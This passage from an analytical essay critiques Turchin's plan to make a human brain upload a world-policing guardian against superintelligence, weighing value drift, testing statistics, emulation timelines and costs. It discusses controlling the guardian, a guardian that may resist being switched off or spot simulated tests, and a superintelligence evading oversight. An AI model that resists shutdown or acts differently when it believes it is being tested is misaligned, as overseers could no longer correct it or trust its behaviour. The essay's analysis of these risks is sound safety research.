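Turchin argues that an upload could hardly redesign itself, but he lists other ways its operators could enhance it, such as breeding better variants with genetic algorithms, stimulating particular brain regions, or merging several uploads into one mind. He concludes that these methods mostly would not cause an intelligence explosion. But even slow improvement can change what a mind cares about, and the operators might not notice until they had made many such changes.

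Copies would drift apart even if nobody edited them. After one calendar year at five times human speed, each copy has five years of experience that the others lack. A copy that hunts for secret weapons laboratories will have lived very differently from one that works on curing aging. Dearnaley expects that copies separated by only a few hours or months could merge again. Merging might limit the divergence, but it would also alter the mind further.

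The scaffold would change the guardian most directly, since Turchin wants it to regulate the upload's emotions and reward useful behaviour. A commenter on *3. Uploading* made a good case for this kind of control, arguing that neuroscientists already know a lot about the brain and could edit, monitor and control an emulation if they had full access to it in a laboratory. He expected the result to be far more aligned than a relatively unknown artificial neural network. He called it "pretty dystopian" to enslave and experiment on a more or less human mind, but would accept it if humanity's survival were at stake.

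This position is consistent, but it gives up the main advantage of an upload. If researchers have to edit the upload until it is aligned, they must first decide which values it should have. Turchin wanted to copy a person because nobody knows which human values to install in an AI.

Rewards raise the same problem, because a brain learns from them. A scaffold that rewarded the guardian for centuries would train it to want whatever earned rewards. If it were rewarded for each dangerous project it stopped, the guardian might learn to see danger in harmless ones.

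So the scaffold brings back the two-agent problem in a milder form, because it only has to set limits, not describe human values in full. But it consists of narrow programs, and the upload it restrains is more intelligent than they are and has centuries to find their weaknesses.

The conflict between controlling the guardian and treating it decently also arises outside Turchin's plan. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that it would be extremely hard to avoid both creating unaligned AI and mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration.

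### How much could testing show?

Turchin's main reply to all these worries is that people can test an upload. If it runs at five times human speed, roughly the limit with current hardware, observing it for 30 subjective years would take six calendar years. If it then serves for Goertzel's 200 years (Turchin sets no term), it would experience 1,000 subjective years as guardian. The test would be 3 percent as long and would take place entirely before the upload has any real power.

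Testing the upload at a higher speed does not help if the guardian also works at that speed. Turchin discusses running an upload a thousand times faster than a human. The 30-year test would then take 11 days, but the guardian's 200-year watch would last 200,000 subjective years. The makers could instead test the upload at five times human speed and run the guardian at human speed. The test could then cover all 200 years in 40 calendar years, but Turchin thinks superintelligence is too close to wait that long.

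Testing many copies at once would give better evidence. Suppose 100 copies each live for 30 subjective years, 3,000 years in total, and none goes bad. By a standard statistical rule, the yearly risk for each copy could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a watch of 1,000 subjective years is 63 percent. To bring the upper limit on that chance down to about 1 percent, the makers would have to test 10,000 copies for 30 years each without a failure.

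Even this calculation is too favourable. It depends on the risk being the same every year, but value drift may build up slowly and appear only after centuries. It also depends on the tests resembling the job, but an uploaded volunteer trained in AI safety would suspect that any world it seemed to rule during a trial was a simulation.

Turchin wants a volunteer who accepts frequent restarts, which suggests a better plan than running the guardian without interruption. Every six calendar years, the operators could restore the guardian to its state at the start of its 30-year test. It would never live longer than the copies in the test, and 34 terms would cover the 200 years. This would greatly reduce slow drift in its values, but not the effects of power.

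However, each new guardian would not remember the previous terms and would depend on records, so whoever kept the records could mislead it. By the last term, its own knowledge of the world would be about two centuries out of date. Someone would also have to be able to switch off a guardian that controls the world and may not want to stop. The plan therefore works only if people can control the guardian, and using an upload was supposed to make that unnecessary.

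### Would the substitutes have human values?

In the functional model that Turchin prefers, engineers can fill each block with any machine-learning method that works. Builders of a true emulation may be tempted to do the same where they do not understand the brain. Finding a method that performs well is much easier than finding the one the brain uses, so a patched emulation might behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge as its nonhuman learning methods took effect. Each patch makes the system more capable without making it more human, which weakens the claim that it has human values. A functional model could consist entirely of such patches.

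In 2023, a LessWrong commenter who had studied neuroscience told Turchin that an emulation must be simplified to run efficiently, but that nobody knows how much simplification is acceptable. With enough simplification, the commenter argued, the result is a "brain-inspired AGI" rather than the person whose brain was scanned, and its makers might as well skip the scan and use public data. The commenter still saw advantages in such a system. Its parts would have known functions, researchers could use the tools of neuroscience to study them and adjust their activity, and people could predict its behaviour from their intuitions about humans better than they can predict a language model's. These are good reasons to think that people could control the system, but they do not show that it would have any particular person's values.

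Turchin suggests that those values could also come from culture. He considers the idea that human minds are nearly blank learners and that culture makes them human, citing children who grew up among animals and could not learn language later. On this view, a network with roughly the brain's architecture could become human by training on human experience. He warns that a mind trained in a cruel environment would copy the cruelty. If values come from training, a copied brain structure contributes little to them, and the makers must still choose the right training data, as with any other AI.

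Turchin has tried to measure how closely his sideload resembles him. Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, report these estimates after about a month of work:

| What they assessed | Estimate | How they assessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 70% correct | Standard questions about his school, friends and work |
| "Vibe" (style and personality) | 20% accurate | His own judgement of "me or not me", plus samples shown to two friends |
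| Brilliant insights | Near zero | Requests for an interesting tweet, among other things |
| Coarseness (share of his memories included) | 10% | About 1,000 pages out of an estimated 10,000 |

These are Turchin's own estimates from 2024. Language models are much better now, so a new sideload would probably score higher. More importantly, none of the four measures concerns values. A sideload could get every fact about someone's school years right and still make different moral choices than that person would.

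Some of the model's failures bear on values. It portrayed Turchin as more aggressive and vulgar than he is, probably because stereotypes about men of his age and nationality outweighed the facts in the prompt. It often failed to follow instructions such as "be more gentle". On complex questions, it tended to drop his personality and answer like an ordinary AI assistant. A guardian with this fault would apply the language model's values, rather than the volunteer's, to the hardest decisions.

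Judges might not notice the difference. Turchin and Sitelew cite an experiment in which Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained the language model GPT-3 to answer as the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell its answers from Dennett's more often than chance, but ordinary readers could not.

On his project page, Turchin writes that a good upload could be a core for AI safety because it is "basically a human inside AI". A sideload is closer to the reverse, with a large AI playing a human. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* warns against building an imitation of a person on top of a huge existing model for a related reason. Its author would train the imitation from scratch, so that if the method failed, the result would probably not start out much smarter than the person being copied.

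## Could an upload arrive in time and police the world?

Turchin concedes that uploading is "catastrophically lagging" behind other AI, which he says makes the discussion purely theoretical. For example, scientists had known the connections in the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* for decades, but nobody had managed to emulate it. He still thinks the plan consists of clear steps "without obvious intractable difficulties": prepare the volunteer, develop brain scanning and build a large enough supercomputer.

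That list leaves out the step that now holds researchers back, which is finding out how each neuron responds to its inputs. A working model must reproduce those responses as well as the connections between neurons. A scan of a dead brain shows the connections, but researchers learn the responses mainly by recording living brains.

### From worms to people

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, reviewed 20 years of progress and found that nobody had yet recorded a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any animal. The state of the field was roughly this:

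| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, in about ten worms | Simulated worm with basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete, for one female brain and one male central nervous system | Whole-brain model that predicts some responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Detailed models of pieces of cortex |
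| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Human-scale simulations that test whether the hardware can cope |

The worm is hard to record partly because it moves. Schons (2026) explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, while its body twists into shapes that no current algorithm can follow. Researchers have recorded about half of the neurons in immobilised worms and less than a third in moving ones. Some larger animals are easier to record, so the worm is weaker evidence than Turchin suggests against emulating larger animals.

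Fly emulation has gone better, though not as well as some headlines implied. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley used the fly's full wiring diagram to model its response to sugar, and the results roughly matched recordings from real flies. But the group had to silence most of the virtual brain, and the model could not fly, socialise or learn. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the emulation had more than 125,000 neurons and controlled a simulated body.

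Eon's chief executive then told Mindplex, in *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, that the company could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. His team had instead connected brain activity that it associates with certain movements to an existing model of a fly's body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that some neuroscientists accused Eon of gross misrepresentation. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed criteria for success. Turchin's project would need such criteria even more, because a human upload could look convincing in a demonstration and still be the wrong person.

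The largest human simulation is much cruder than the fly models. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but MRI is far too coarse to show single cells. Each simulated neuron had only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one.

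Newer projects still work at this coarse scale. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The imaging will not show individual neurons, so the result will not be an upload. Ruohan Zhang, who led a recent review of such "digital twins", says in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* that the limit is how much of one living brain researchers can observe and keep up with, rather than how many cells they can simulate.

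Optical methods can record about a million neurons 20 times a second. Schons estimates that recording a whole human brain would require tracking 86 billion neurons 200 times a second, which is nearly a million times as much data. He expects researchers to fill this gap by inferring what neurons do from their structure and chemistry in dead tissue, but he calls this approach speculative.

### Would it come before AGI?

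Schons offers these dates and budgets for a first convincing emulation, and describes the human one as optimistic:

- **Fruit fly or young fish:** three to eight years, for about $100 million.
- **Mouse:** the 2030s, for about $1 billion.
- **Human:** the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars.

He adds that the human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years, which extends the range to the late 2090s. Even the lower budget depends on mapping becoming much cheaper, since he estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices. The Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, also expects human emulation in a few decades, but its view is hardly independent because one of its investigators wrote the 2025 report with Schons.

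These dates are also for a different kind of emulation than the one Turchin needs. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many people and so to be generic. He treats a copy of a particular person, with that person's memories and personality, as a further and more speculative step. Turchin's plan requires such a copy because the project chooses its volunteer for known values.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. Some of those who doubt that emulation can help with AI safety expect AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, assuming that this happens this century. A human emulation would arrive at least a decade too late on the faster forecast, but might arrive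 at about the same time as AGI on the slower one if Schons's optimistic date holds and a generic brain is good enough.

AGI could speed up the work by designing better experiments and tracing neurons through the scans at almost no cost, but it could not make the chemistry faster. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before researchers can experiment on them. Researchers would then want to try the whole process on mice, because scanning a human brain destroys it and they could not go back for anything they missed. Finishing the human scan within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes. One estimate of the total time is six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year, not including tests of the finished upload.

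Turchin's plan requires the upload to be the first advanced AI, which it cannot be if it arrives a year after AGI. The world would have no guardian during that year, when it most needed one.

### How strong would it be?

Turchin says that running an upload 1,000 times faster would increase its performance roughly log(1000) times. He does not say which base he means or how he measures performance. The base makes a large difference:

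| Base of the logarithm | 1,000 times human speed | 5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| *e* (about 2.718) | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 2.3 |

The formula cannot be right as it stands, because at ordinary human speed it gives log(1), which is zero in every base, so the upload would achieve nothing. In base 10, an upload running five times faster than a human would perform worse than a human. Adding 1 to the logarithm fixes this. Depending on the base, the upload then performs 4 to 11 times as well as a human at a thousandfold speed-up, and 1.7 to 3.3 times as well at a fivefold one.

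The idea behind the formula is plausible for hard problems, where each extra year of thought tends to achieve less than the year before. But it fits routine surveillance poorly, because a mind that runs five times faster can read five times as many reports.

Timing limits a detailed emulation on current hardware to about five times human speed. The emulation updates its neurons 10,000 times per simulated second, and its chips must exchange results before each new step. This leaves 100 microseconds per step at human speed and 20 at five times human speed. The calculation alone takes about 11 microseconds, so ten times human speed, which leaves only 10, is already too fast. A thousandfold speed-up would leave 0.1 microseconds per step, but a single message across the network and back takes about 1 microsecond.

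Memory determines the cost of running an upload. Turchin's guess of about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes has held up well, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation needs one to three times that. The H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes. Including the data the emulation must store for learning, an upload needs about 20,000 H100s as a central estimate, with a range from 10,000 to 40,000. At $2 per chip per hour, one upload costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

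One projection puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One percent of them could run a police force of 20 uploads. If each upload ran at five times human speed and worked 16 hours of every subjective day, it would do the work of ten people on eight-hour shifts, and the whole force would do the work of 200. In his companion paper on narrow AI, Turchin puts the staff of the US National Security Agency at about 40,000. Uploads running on every AI chip in the world would do the work of only half that many people.

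Engineers might be able to run uploads with much less computing power by training a smaller neural network to imitate the full emulation. But nobody knows whether the smaller network would still think like the original person after several years. The 20,000 chips that run one upload could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

### Weak enough to be safe, strong enough to win

Turchin wants a guardian of roughly human intelligence so that a group of people can follow its reasoning and check its actions. But a more intelligent machine could presumably also follow the guardian's reasoning and work out how to evade it.

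The upload might never have to face a superintelligence, because its job is to prevent anyone from building one. Until someone does, its opponents are people, who need chips, electricity and staff, all of which leave traces. Human inspectors already look for secret nuclear programmes without being more intelligent than the physicists who run them. An upload with good information could plausibly look for secret AI projects in the same way.

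In that role, however, narrow AI would do most of the watching and the upload would decide how to respond. Turchin's abstract describes the guardian as the operating system of most computers, but a program that needs 20,000 chips cannot run on a laptop. He concedes elsewhere in the draft that the first uploads would need the biggest supercomputers and "could not be used widely". The part of the guardian that runs on most computers would therefore have to be ordinary software. The upload would add very little power, but its judgement would matter a great deal if the alternative were to let software order raids on laboratories.

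This arrangement works only while the guardian misses nothing important. If one project escapes it and produces a superintelligence, the guardian becomes the weaker side. And if building the upload requires AGI, machines at least as intelligent as the guardian will exist before it starts work, and they will be far easier to copy.

The upload's makers could give it more powerful tools, but software that can find and defeat a hidden superintelligence would itself be very dangerous, even with a human in charge. So an upload could perhaps enforce a ban on human developers who had not yet built a superintelligence, but it is a poor candidate for defeating one that already exists.

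### Would the research hasten superintelligence?

One objection, which Turchin attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, is that creating an upload may not stop people from later building a nonhuman superintelligence, and may even help them by giving them insights and tools. Turchin replies that this will not be a problem because the upload's job will be to prevent superintelligence.

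The reply covers only the time after the guardian starts work. Most of the insights would appear during the decades of research before that, when there would be no guardian.

Critics of emulation research have since developed this worry into a more detailed argument about partial brain emulations. These are working models of some part or mechanism of the brain, such as a single neuron that behaves accurately over long periods. The argument runs as follows:

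1. Some parts of the brain are much easier to model than others, so researchers will master many of them long before they can emulate a person.
2. Some of those parts will be mechanisms that make humans intelligent.
3. AI developers can put such mechanisms into their own systems without copying whatever makes people humane.
4. Emulation research is therefore harmful until it succeeds completely, and it will probably stall before then.

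A secret project might keep its partial results secret, but it would need many people over many years, and some of them would change jobs. Researchers could also try to copy a brain without understanding it, but anyone who can copy a whole brain could copy a small piece of one much earlier. Leaving out the brain's learning mechanisms would remove much of the danger, but a guardian needs them.

Turchin anticipated much of this. He replies that the biggest effect has already happened, with the success of brain-inspired neural networks. He also argues that others will pursue brain-like AI whatever emulation researchers do, so emulation research adds little to the danger. He adds that "all roads into the future are dangerous", so showing that one road is dangerous doesn't count for much. This last reply is weak because some roads are more dangerous than others.

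His other replies have some evidence behind them. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, owe little or nothing to neuroscience, and the same is true of training them on human feedback. By one rough calculation, spending $100 million on emulation would make advanced AI arrive about a day sooner. The critics answer that AI has taken little from brain research so far because that research has not got very far, and that an emulation project close to success would produce much more that AI developers could use. The company Flourish, which reportedly has $500 million, is already looking for the brain's "core algorithm".

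Both sides could be right, since the danger may be negligible today and serious later. If AGI arrives long before anyone understands the brain, emulation research will have done little harm, but the guardian will be too late. If emulation comes first, its partial results will be most useful to AI developers just before the guardian is ready. Turchin's plan works only in the second case, so he cannot dismiss the danger by pointing to the small effect of neuroscience so far.

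### Buying the time first

The upload is supposed to gain time, but creating it also takes time. Turchin suggests using AI police to gain that time, which is circular because policing is the upload's job. He also suggests speeding up work on brain scanning and neural probes.

Speeding up the science is not circular, and the field has room to grow. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a budget like the AI industry's would surely bring the dates forward. But Schons doubts that even advanced AI would shorten the research as much as people hope, because the work consists of many physical steps that depend on one another. A crash programme would also be the type of emulation research most likely to produce dangerous partial results.

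The companion paper keeps the idea of AI police but avoids the circularity by first giving that role to a secret service with narrow AI. Once in control, the service either bans advanced AI or lets it develop slowly along some safe path, and the upload may become possible afterwards.

The order makes sense, but the first stage has to last a very long time. A ban on AGI also rules out the AGI that might have cut the wait for an upload to about a year, so the regime would have to last until the dates Schons gives. If it has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 32 percent chance of surviving the 22 years to 2048 and a 2.5 percent chance of lasting until 2098, the far end of his range. With a 1 percent yearly risk, the figures are 80 and 48 percent. According to the companion paper, a decisive lead from narrow AI may last no more than a year, so the service would have to turn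 a brief advantage into lasting control almost at once.

The service could let a carefully confined AGI work on the upload to shorten the wait. But if people can build an AGI safe enough for this, Turchin's pessimism about alignment is at least partly wrong, and they might do better to use that AGI directly.

If the narrow Nanny does survive for decades, it will already be guarding the world, and nobody will need an upload to stop superintelligence. An upload might still be a better ruler than a secret service, which Turchin considers the less moral option, and it might supervise a slow and careful return to AI research. In either case the agency would have to hand over control of the world, and Turchin does not explain why it would. He suggests uniting the two approaches by having human-like AIs work inside the agency, but an upload in that position would be working for the agency.
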